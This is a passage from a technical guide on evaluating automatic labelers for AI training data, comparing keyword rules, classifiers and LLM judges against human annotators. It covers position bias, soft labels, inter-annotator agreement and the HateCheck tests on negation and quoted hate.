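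Newer judges still show position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, which has harder pairs with objectively correct labels. The average was about 10 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7 percent on MT-Bench to 38 percent on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percent.

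Randomizing the order is an alternative that takes less compute. It stops position bias from favoring one source of responses across the dataset, but the bias still affects each label.

### Turning the output into a label

The builder can read the verdict from the judge's written answer or from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible answers. Any model can supply a written answer, though a program then has to extract the verdict and handle replies in the wrong format. Probabilities carry more information, but most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study didn't expose them.

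A label that keeps the probability is called a soft label, while a hard label records only the winner. Let $d$ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and let $p$ be the soft label for A. The reward-model loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. For the Python pair, with $p = 0.60$, training aims for a score difference of about 0.41. With a hard label, $p = 1$ and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

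In *Constitutional AI*, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned first, it usually picked a winner in its reasoning, which pushed the final probability close to 0 or 1 and made the label nearly hard. The researchers got better behavior by limiting these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. In the formula above, that caps the target difference at 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a label of 0.99.

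### Discarding uncertain pairs

A builder can also abstain by dropping pairs on which the judge is unsure. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score how harmful several responses to a prompt are, and pairs two responses only when their scores differ by more than a set threshold. For comparisons, a builder might require that the winner average at least 0.70 and win in both orders. The Python pair would fail both tests.

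A strict threshold removes many wrong labels, but it also removes borderline prompts, which are the most important for teaching a policy model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Before settling on a threshold, the builder should have people label a sample from both sides of it and check which kinds of prompts it removes.

### Fixing the model version and settings

Every label needs a record of the raw output and the settings that produced it: the exact model, the full prompt with any examples, the order of the responses, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Changing any of these settings creates a different labeler.

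The model's name may not be enough to identify it, because a provider can later point an undated name to a different model. Norman and colleagues used one judge with a dated name, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", and another with an undated one, "gpt-4o". They describe their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026 because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that others may be unable to reproduce their labels exactly, since the hosted versions of PaLM 2 can change.

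Running an open-weight model locally avoids this problem. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, for instance, fits on one data-center GPU. Builders who use a hosted judge can keep a small fixed set of pairs and rerun it before each batch of labeling. A jump in the number of changed verdicts would suggest the model has changed.

### How repeatable judges are

Two studies of repeatability seem to disagree. Norman and colleagues ran each judge three to five times on the same pairs and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but also works for more than two sets of labels. On MT-Bench, alpha averaged 0.94 and was highest for Qwen 3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988).

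In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on part of the same benchmark and found much lower agreement. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. The Qwen model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of pairs. On a simpler task, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79.

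The most obvious explanation is temperature, which Norman and colleagues set to zero and Haldar and Hockenmaier set to 0.6. At 0.6, random sampling can change a word early in the reasoning, which can lead to a different verdict. Norman and colleagues also suppressed or limited built-in reasoning where they could, and the two studies used different models and prompts. Neither study separates these causes, but the results can both hold because a judge's repeatability depends on its settings.

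A highly repeatable judge can still be severely biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges mentioned earlier that strongly favored one position, were also the most repeatable on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the positions. A repeatability test presents the responses in the same order every time, so a judge that always picked the first response would get a perfect score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows formally that reliability and validity, as it measures them, place no bound on each other.

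Low repeatability still limits how accurate single verdicts can be. If each pair has one correct label, at least one verdict must be wrong whenever three verdicts on the same pair conflict. Haldar and Hockenmaier's Qwen judge gave conflicting verdicts on 38.7 percent of pairs, so it made at least one error on each of those pairs.

Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against turning off random sampling because doing so lowered accuracy on the summary task, but the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, about the size of the ordinary variation between runs or smaller. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. *Constitutional AI* also found a small gain from averaging five reasoned answers, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several rationales reduced agreement with people. Repeated runs with the candidates in the same order can't remove position bias, because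 every run shares it.

### What "opaque" means

A judge with public weights, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can still be opaque, and its written reasoning may not explain its labels. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include invented language that isn't in the policy it was asked to apply. *Constitutional AI* found that when a model criticized and then revised its own responses, the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. A good result therefore doesn't show that the stated reason is true. A judge's verdict can also depend on something missing from its written reasoning, as the experiment with invented dates showed.

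A judge's label is also harder to reproduce. With version 3 of the refusal rule, a person can work out the label by hand from the response and the pattern. Regenerating a judge's verdict requires calling the model again. The model may give a different answer, and the call is impossible if the provider has withdrawn that version. A stored transcript shows what the judge returned but can't establish the reason for the verdict.

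Builders can still test a judge by changing one feature of the input and checking whether the label changes. For example, they can swap the order of two responses. Similar tests can reveal a preference for longer responses, a certain style or the judge's own writing, but only if someone thinks to run them.

### Combining human and model curation

Besides using model judges to replace human preference labels, developers now use them to evaluate models and to provide rubric-based rewards on tasks where no program can check the answer, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One large recent pipeline for preference data uses people to guide the judges.

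For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training reward models. In the first stage, people labeled a small "gold" set. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language-model judges labeled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set to find its mistakes. They then retrieved unverified pairs similar to the ones it got wrong and had a group of judges label them, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

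The second stage used no human labeling. If the best reward model from the first stage gave a pair's existing label a probability above 0.5, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, the judges decided. This threshold is lenient, since a wrong label passes whenever the reward model makes the same mistake. As another check, the researchers trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs alone.

Many of the discarded labels seem to have been backwards. When Liu and colleagues reversed discarded pairs and added them to the training data, their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

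Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the pipeline separately, though only in the first round. Filtering by judges alone improved the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points, and adding retrieved human-labeled examples to the judges' prompts added 0.9 points. They suggest that the judges may have been too weak and that stronger ones might do better.

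The usefulness of the human labels also depended on how annotators worked. Their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which included written guidance for each pair and access to outside tools.

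## Measuring both labelers against human annotators

The Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments showed that the value of human labels depends on how people produce them. This matters even more for reference labels, because if the annotators were careless, a labeler's correct labels can be counted as errors.

### Making the reference labels

Two or more people label the same items following one guideline, without seeing each other's answers or the automatic labels. The researchers measure how often these annotators agree and then resolve any disagreements.

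Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models word their refusals. They tested a draft guideline in three pilot rounds on 20 to 25 responses, discussing disagreements and revising the text after each round. Two of them then independently labeled 100 other responses, chosen to cover different models and kinds of harm. They calculated agreement before resolving the disputes, because resolving them first would have made agreement perfect by construction.

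The guideline also covers responses that announce a refusal and then deliver the content, or the reverse. Annotators had to judge each response by what it delivered. Under this rule, the two annotators agreed for all 100 responses on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. They had helped write the guideline, so people who had only read it might agree less often.

Annotators can settle a dispute by discussion, by asking another person to decide, or by majority vote. Three annotators choosing between two labels can't tie, but with a third label such as "partial refusal" they can give three different answers. The guideline should state in advance how to handle that case. Dropping disputed items makes the test easier for every labeler. The original labels are worth keeping because the final label doesn't show whether the annotators agreed from the start.

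The sample also has to contain enough positives. If 2 percent of responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about four, which is too few to measure recall. Researchers can add responses that either labeler flagged and weight the counts back to the original proportions. People still need to read some responses that neither labeler flagged to find harmful ones that both missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

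Raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both annotators, is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators check 1,000 responses for harm. Both mark the same 20 as harmful, each marks another 30 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 920. They agree on 940 responses, or 94 percent. Yet each annotator marked 50 responses as harmful, and the other marked only 20 of those.

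Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the annotators labeled independently but kept their own label frequencies. Each annotator marks 5 percent of responses as harmful. By chance, both would label a response "harmful" $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ of the time and "harmless" $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$ of the time, so $p_e = 0.905$. Kappa is then $(0.94 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about 0.37.

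A labeler that never flagged anything would agree with either annotator on 95 percent of these responses, more often than the annotators agree with each other, but its kappa would be zero. If each annotator had marked half the responses as harmful, 94 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

The same thing happens with real labels. Li and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 judge with their final human labels on 77 responses that did not comply. For each of five features, the judge and the human labels disagreed on three responses, so agreement was 96.1 percent. But kappa ranged from 0.55, for a preface explaining the request before the refusal, to 0.92, for an offer to help with something else. A kappa of 0.55 results if, for example, one labeler finds the feature in three responses and the other in four, with only two in common. For a sixth feature, hedging, every human and judge label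 was "absent", so agreement was 100 percent and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

Kappa falls as a label becomes rarer, even if the labelers' error rates stay the same, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. It also doesn't show whether a labeler flags too much or too little. Researchers often describe values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair" and from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", but these names are conventions and don't show whether a labeler is good enough for a particular use. The four counts used to calculate kappa are more informative and fit in a small table.

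Cohen's kappa compares two labelers. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more annotators, ideally with the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels and for labels that have an order. Its formula is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale of safe, controversial and unsafe, alpha can give more weight to a disagreement between safe and unsafe than to one between safe and controversial.

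### A keyword list and two models on refusals

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and needed to know which responses were refusals. To choose a labeler, they had two annotators label 200 responses drawn from all 32 models. The annotators agreed on 90.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.81, and settled the other 19 by discussion. The consensus labels included 94 refusals.

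One candidate was a published list of 31 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". It labels a response as a refusal if any of the phrases occurs in it. The published precision and recall give these counts:

| | Refusal by the consensus | Not a refusal by the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the keyword list | 53 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 41 | 102 |

When the list flagged a response, it was right 93 percent of the time. But it found only 56 percent of the refusals. Because the sample had 94 refusals, the true figure could plausibly be from about 46 to 66 percent. Most of the refusals it missed were indirect and used none of the 31 phrases.

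Quan and colleagues tested the SORRY-Bench classifier and GPT-4o on the same responses. The classifier is a small Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human refusal labels. GPT-4o was prompted as a judge without examples.

| Labeler | Agreement with the consensus | Kappa | Refusals missed (of 94) | False alarms (of 106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 77.5% | 0.54 | 41 | 4 |
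| SORRY-Bench classifier | 90.0% | 0.80 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 0.88 | 10 | 2 |

The keyword list raised fewer false alarms than the classifier, and GPT-4o raised fewer still. But the list missed many refusals. A builder who used it to remove refusals from these 200 responses would leave 41 of them in, and one who used it to estimate the refusal rate would report 28.5 percent instead of 47 percent.

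Quan and colleagues chose the classifier, partly because they had about 20,000 responses to label and it runs on a single GPU with no per-call fee. They also pointed out that its kappa of 0.80 nearly matches the annotators' 0.81. But the classifier's kappa measures its agreement with the annotators' consensus, while the annotators' kappa measures how well two of them agreed before reaching that consensus.

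A fairer comparison is with an individual annotator, whose agreement with the consensus can be calculated from the published figures. The two annotators disagreed on 19 of the 200 responses, and because only two labels were available, the consensus must have matched one of them each time. On average, an annotator therefore matched the consensus on 190.5 responses, or about 95 percent. GPT-4o comes close to that rate, and the classifier falls five percentage points short. The comparison favors the annotators a little because the consensus came from their own labels.

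### Why a similar rule scored 0.80 elsewhere

Phrase matching did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Three of the researchers labeled responses to all 450 XSTest prompts, both safe and unsafe. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.80, and the WildGuard classifier at 0.93.

The gap between 0.54 and 0.80 comes from a difference in raw agreement, not from chance correction. The phrase rule in the XSTest study agreed with people on 90 percent of responses, compared with 77.5 percent in the other study. Refusals and answers were fairly evenly balanced in both studies, so expected chance agreement was about 0.5 in each.

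Part of the reason is that the evaluations counted different responses. The XSTest figures cover only the 401 responses on which the annotators agreed, while Quan and colleagues kept disputed responses and used the label reached by discussion. Leaving out disputed cases can raise a score considerably. WildGuard's labels matched the consensus on 96.3 percent of the 401 responses but matched the majority label on only 89.5 percent of all 450.

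There is no comparable figure for phrase matching on the full set, but its agreement with individual annotators ranged from 84.1 to 87.6 percent. This is below 90 percent but well above the 77.5 percent in the toxin study, so dropping the disputed responses seems to explain only part of the difference.

The rest probably comes from differences in refusal phrasing, since Quan and colleagues sampled 32 models from many developers. The two studies also used different lists and kinds of requests. Neither varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so their results don't show how much each contributed. A builder can't assume that a phrase list will keep its published accuracy on another set of models.

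In one disputed XSTest response, the model writes that it can't give specific pest control advice because it is an AI, then provides general information about bed bugs. In another, it responds to a request for a restaurant with a question about what food the friend likes. WildGuard labeled both as refusals, and the annotators were divided.

The paper's numbers suggest that WildGuard leans in one direction on these responses, although the paper describes them as ambiguous cases, not systematic classifier errors. WildGuard's two agreement rates imply that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses, where guessing would have matched about half. It also agreed with the second annotator on 94.9 percent of all responses, while that annotator agreed with each of the other two on only 89.7 percent. WildGuard and the second annotator may both have been using a broader definition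 of refusal. A guideline on how to label partial help would have settled many of these cases before anyone compared labelers.

### A precise rule and its invisible misses

Keyword rules can be very precise on a narrow task. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) examines how models respond to questions that have no valid answer, such as a division by zero. Du and Hu changed the models' internal activations and counted how often this made a model abstain or stop abstaining. Their first detector of abstention looked for words such as "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution".

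In an audit of 4,500 responses, the detector flagged 751, and the reviewers rejected four of these flags, giving a precision of about 99.5 percent. A language model helped assign the audit labels, and one of the researchers checked the uncertain cases. High precision is easier to achieve on this task because people rarely write "undefined" in a correct answer to an ordinary sum.

But the audit could not measure recall. Its labels were "flip", "no flip" and "false positive", where a flip is a change in whether the model abstained. It had no label for an abstention that the keywords had missed, so the low error count is not evidence about the 3,749 responses without a flip.

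Du and Hu later applied a broader written rubric to the same kind of output and found that the keyword list had missed most responses to coding questions that correctly named the resulting error, such as "raises TypeError". In one test of Mistral 7B on code, the new rubric raised the number of abstentions counted before any intervention from 14 to 27. They were measuring how many of these abstentions their intervention removed, so the larger starting group changed the main result, lowering the estimated effect from 71 to 44 percentage points.

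With the new rubric, the researchers also found false positives that the earlier audit had missed. The keyword detector had counted some responses as abstentions even though they gave a definite answer and then added an irrelevant warning, such as saying the result is 20 and then mentioning indexing errors. It also counted repetitive nonsense that some models produced under strong interventions if the text happened to contain a listed word. On questions about a passage, one apparent effect shrank from 34 points to 4 once the researchers stopped counting this nonsense.

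The figure of four errors in 751 depends on what the first audit's rubric counted as an error. The detector is still a good example of what rules can do, because most of its flags were easy to confirm and the later corrections were easy to explain. A builder who needs a small, clean set of abstentions could reasonably use such a rule. To estimate how many abstentions exist, the builder would also have to read a sample of the responses the rule did not flag.

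### Three labelers, three rates

Labelers can diverge even more when the label is open to interpretation. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, looked at whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. Twelve open-weight models answered questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and they switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young called the reasoning "faithful" if it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer, and applied three labelers to each of these cases.

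| Labeler | Share of cases labeled faithful |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, with three judges voting on cases that no pattern matched | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as a separate judge | 69.7% |

The combined labeler's rate had to be at least as high as that of the patterns alone, because its judges could only add cases to those the patterns had already accepted. The combined labeler and Sonnet agreed on 73.1 percent of cases, but kappa was only 0.28, because both labelers applied the label "faithful" so often that chance would produce most of that agreement.

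The result varied greatly with the type of hint. When the hint was a suggestion from someone such as a professor, the combined labeler labeled 97.3 percent of the reasoning as faithful, compared with 53.9 percent for Sonnet. Kappa was 0.06. Only the combined labeler labeled the reasoning as faithful in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two.

For hints involving the grader, the combined labeler labeled 80.6 percent of cases "faithful" and Sonnet labeled 77.7 percent "faithful", but the two disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases. Only the combined labeler chose "faithful" in 313 of those, and only Sonnet did in the other 230, so most of the differences canceled out in the totals. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that two labelers agree on individual cases, which matters because training uses the individual labels.

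In a typical dispute, a model writes "The professor suggested answer B", describes a careful analysis, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The patterns accept this because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because the model presents the answer as the product of its own analysis. Young concludes that the patterns test whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Sonnet tests whether the reasoning treats the hint as a reason for the answer.

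The 883-to-2 split supports this view, since random errors would have gone in both directions. But a judge with a consistent bias would also produce a one-sided split, and the study has no human labels that could be used to distinguish bias from a stricter standard.

A written definition of "faithful" helps more than the statistics do, because neither labeler can be called wrong until someone has chosen one. If "faithful" means acknowledging the hint as a factor in the answer, accepting the professor example is probably an error. If it means mentioning the hint at all, Sonnet was wrong to reject the example. Other labels look doubtful under either definition. For example, Sonnet counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as acknowledging a hint placed in the question's metadata.

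The combined labeler can also mix two definitions in a single column of labels, because its patterns accept any mention while its judges may apply a stricter test to the remaining cases. The choice of labeler also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the combined labeler and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends running at least two labelers and reporting the range. A dataset builder must also decide which definition the labels should follow.

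### Errors that an average hides

A labeler's average agreement with human annotators can hide large differences between the models that wrote the texts. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the GPT-5-mini judge agreed with human hate-speech labels on 86.4 percent of an older set of model-written texts and 87.6 percent of a new sample of 900. In the new sample, its labels differed from the human labels on 36 percent of the texts written by OPT, an older Meta model, and on none of those written by GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS.

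The perfect scores are probably due to easy material. The judge labeled none of the text from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS in the study as hateful, and the models declined most of the requests. A builder who tested a judge only on models that rarely produce hateful text would overestimate its accuracy on models that produce it more often.

On the older set, accuracy also depended on which group the text was about. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. The study did not test a keyword list, so its results don't show whether one would have done better or worse on these groups.

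### Human agreement as a ceiling

Researchers treat agreement between human annotators as a rough ceiling for automatic labelers. If two annotators agree on 90 percent of responses, a labeler that agrees with each of them on 90 percent does about as well as another annotator would. To match one of them on 99 percent, it would have to reproduce that person's habits as well as follow the guideline.

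Labelers and people can only be compared if both are tested the same way. On the 401 XSTest responses with a unanimous label, each annotator matches the consensus 100 percent of the time by definition, so WildGuard's 96.3 percent agreement there does not mean it outperformed the annotators. On the full set, WildGuard agreed with individual annotators on 88.0 to 94.9 percent of responses, and the annotators agreed with one another on 89.7 to 95.3 percent. This is good evidence that WildGuard performed about as well as another annotator. Phrase matching did worse overall, but it came within half a point of WildGuard when compared with the first annotator alone, so a study using only that annotator would have shown almost no difference between the two labelers.

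A clearer guideline can raise agreement among human annotators. Li and colleagues' annotators agreed perfectly on whether a model had complied, and their judge reached a kappa of 0.86 against the same labels. The gap was wider for finer features of the wording, where the annotators' average kappa was 0.95, while the judge's was 0.61 for whether the response provided a substantive alternative and 0.59 for whether it suggested a morally better course of action. The judge is good enough to count refusals in that dataset but much less reliable for describing them. Agreement has to be measured separately for each label, since people who agree about refusals may not agree about sarcasm or about what a user is requesting.

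High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Two annotators can share a misunderstanding, and a guideline can produce consistent labels for the wrong concept. If a guideline told annotators to mark any response containing "sorry" as a refusal, they would agree almost perfectly with one another and with a keyword-based labeler.

### Testing whether a model may replace an annotator

Kappa has no set threshold above which a model can acceptably replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether it can. The test requires at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 items that they have labeled.

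The test leaves out one annotator at a time and uses the others as the standard. For each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label, and the excluded annotator's score is calculated the same way. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label a response, and the test leaves out Ana. If Ben, Chloe and the judge all say "refusal" and Ana says "not a refusal", the judge scores 1 and Ana scores 0. If Ben and Chloe disagree with each other, the judge and Ana both score 0.5, whichever label they chose.

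Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as excluded annotator $j$, and let $\rho^h_j$ be the share on which the annotator scores at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. The judge beats annotator $j$ if the data support

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon.$$

Because the judge is cheaper than a person, the allowance $\varepsilon$ lets it pass even if it is slightly worse.

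To decide whether the data support this, the test takes the difference between the two indicators on each item and runs a paired t-test. With $\bar d$ for the average difference in the annotator's favor, $s$ for its standard deviation and $n$ for the number of items, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose that on 100 responses the judge does better than Ana on seven, Ana does better on eight, and they tie on 85. Then $\bar d = 0.01$ and $s$ is about 0.39. With an allowance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $t$ is about $-2.3$ and the p-value is about 0.01, so the judge passes. With no allowance, $t$ would be about 0.3 and the judge would not pass, even though it did almost as well as Ana. Because the outcome can depend on $\varepsilon$, researchers should fix it before they see the results.

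The test repeats this for each annotator and corrects the p-values for the number of comparisons. If the judge wins against at least half of the annotators, Calderon and colleagues consider the replacement justified. To compare several judges, they recommend averaging $\rho^f_j$ over all annotators rather than counting wins, because with three annotators the count can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The formulas don't require the labeler to be a language model, so a builder can run the same test on a keyword list.

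Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure with six models on ten datasets. Closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, did better than open ones and passed on eight datasets. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped on most datasets. Asking for reasoning first or combining several judges did not help as much.

The basic test has the same weakness as raw agreement when a label is rare. Suppose three annotators label 100 responses and all mark the same five as harmful. A labeler that never flags anything ties with them on 95 responses and loses on five. The average difference is 0.05, and with an allowance of 0.1 the t-statistic is again about $-2.3$. By this test, the useless labeler beats all three annotators, even after the correction. Calderon and colleagues discuss a modified version for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a harm labeler on ordinary traffic would need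 something like it.

The test result also depends on how careful the annotators are. Careless annotators agree with one another less, so a mediocre judge can look like an adequate replacement. Passing the test shows that a judge is comparable to these annotators on this kind of data, but the judge could still do badly on a group of texts that makes up a small part of the sample.

### Keeping some disagreement

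Converting several human labels into one discards information about how contested the item was. Young cites Barbara Plank, who argues that variation in human labels is often a real property of subjective tasks and that models of the data should include it. Young also cites a study by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, in which a toxicity classifier's apparent performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once they accounted for disagreement among annotators, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring against a single "correct" label had obscured how often reasonable annotators would have rejected the classifier's answer.

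A soft label can keep this information by recording the share of votes, such as 0.67 for response A if two of three annotators prefer it. Three votes give a very rough estimate, however, because a two-to-one split is statistically compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent of annotators. Soft labels therefore make most sense when many people have labeled each item or when the builder averages over many similar items.

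Soft labels are also a poor fix for a vague guideline. The annotators seem to have disagreed about whether partial help with bed bugs counts as a refusal, and probably not about what the model had written. Recording their vote as "67 percent refusal" would preserve that confusion in the training data, while a new category or one more sentence in the guideline could resolve it.

Two careful people can read the same guideline, understand the same joke and still disagree about whether it is offensive. A developer may still have to choose one answer for the policy model to follow. That choice is easier to defend, and to revise later, if the dataset records the annotators' votes along with the chosen label.

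## Testing on negation, reported speech and sarcasm

A labeler can match human labels well on a random sample and still fail on kinds of sentences that are rare in it. Negation, reported speech and sarcasm are hard for any labeler that relies on individual words. Negation reverses a claim but keeps almost all of its words. In reported speech, a writer repeats someone's words without asserting them. A sarcastic writer means something other than the literal words, often the opposite.

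Version 3 of the refusal rule, which looks for "I can't" or "I cannot" shortly before a verb such as "help", fails on all of them:

| Response | Guideline | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | refusal | refusal |
| "I never said I can't help with that. Here is the command." | not a refusal | refusal (wrong) |
| "Your old assistant wrote, 'I can't help with that.' Here is the command." | not a refusal | refusal (wrong) |
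| "Oh, sure, I'll get right on burning down your school." | refusal | not a refusal (wrong) |

The negated and reported examples contain the refusal phrase but aren't refusals. The sarcastic one is a refusal, but it contains no phrase that a list would include. Chatbots rarely refuse sarcastically, but users are often sarcastic, and developers label users' messages too.

A judge model reads the whole response, so it could label all four correctly. Builders still have to test whether it does, because trained models can also rely on individual words.

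### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two nearly identical texts that need different labels, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". If a labeler gives both the same label, it has missed the difference in meaning.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test suite for hate speech detection built on this principle. It covers 29 functions, each a type of statement with one correct label. Eighteen are ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other 11 are harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, including negated hate and denouncements that quote hate. The researchers drew the functions from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems also flag people who quote abuse to call it out. Röttger later took a similar approach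 in XSTest.

Most of HateCheck's test cases come from templates into which the researchers inserted the names of seven groups. Five annotators labeled each case, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728 cases. HateCheck tests negation and reported speech but leaves out humor, and therefore sarcasm, because people disagree too much about whether a joke is hateful.

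The same method works for other labels. To test a refusal labeler, a builder can take responses that it labels correctly, change as few words as possible to reverse the correct label, and ask several people to label the results without telling them the intended labels. Seven different sentences take more effort to write than seven versions of one template, but they give much more evidence, because a labeler that fails on "No immigrant deserves to die" will probably fail on the same sentence about another group.

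About 69 percent of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so a labeler that flagged everything would be 69 percent accurate, which is better than three of the four systems that Röttger and colleagues tested. One remedy is to report accuracy separately for each function, as they did. Another is to give credit for a pair of cases with opposite labels only when the labeler gets both right, so that flagging everything scores zero.

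### HateCheck's results by function

The four systems date from around 2020, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Two were classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, and trained on different collections of labeled tweets. The other two were commercial systems, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the moderation company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each system labeled correctly for six of the 29 functions.

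| Function | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hate ("I hate immigrants") | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate expressed by negation ("Immigrant lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Denouncement that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
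| Denouncement that refers to hate without quoting it | harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught nearly all direct hate but also flagged 96 percent of the sentences that negated it. SiftNinja did very well on negated hate, but only because it labeled almost everything harmless, including 91 percent of the hateful cases. Testing it on only the harmless half of the pairs would have hidden this failure.

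The other three systems labeled at least 98 percent of harmless swearing correctly, and Perspective also caught every case of hateful swearing, so they were not simply matching bad words. But they had not learned that negated or quoted hate can be harmless too. Röttger and colleagues suggest that gaps in the training data may be responsible, although a test of inputs and outputs can't establish the cause.

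A good score on one function shows only that the labeler lacks that particular weakness. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, so a labeler that handles them may still fail on a long conversation.

Adding test pairs to a failing labeler's training data can make the labeler look much better on the test than it is elsewhere, so at least some pairs, including whole types of pairs, should stay out of training. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT classifiers on HateCheck. Accuracy improved even on held-out functions, as long as the training data included related ones. It did not improve when they held out a whole class of functions, such as everything involving negation. Training on HateCheck also lowered scores on ordinary hate speech data.

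### A negation rule on three sentences

Rule-based labelers often handle negation by checking for a negation word near the match. NegEx, an algorithm for medical notes, works roughly this way, so it does not count "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia. A simple version for hate speech might flag "hate" followed by the name of a group, unless "not", "never" or a word ending in "n't" appears in the five words before "hate".

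| Sentence | Negation word in the window | Rule's label |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants." | none | hateful |
| "I don't hate immigrants." | "don't" | harmless |
| "I'm not joking, I hate immigrants." | "not" | harmless (wrong) |

In the last sentence, "not" applies to "joking", but the rule measures only distance. Ending the window at a comma would fix this sentence but fail on "I don't, and never will, hate immigrants", where a comma separates both negation words from "hate". A longer window would catch negation words farther from the word they apply to, but also more that apply to something else.

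The rule also can't find hate that negation creates, because it can only cancel matches. "Immigrant lives do not matter" contains no hateful word, so the labeler can't match it unless its author adds the whole phrase.

### How language models handle negation

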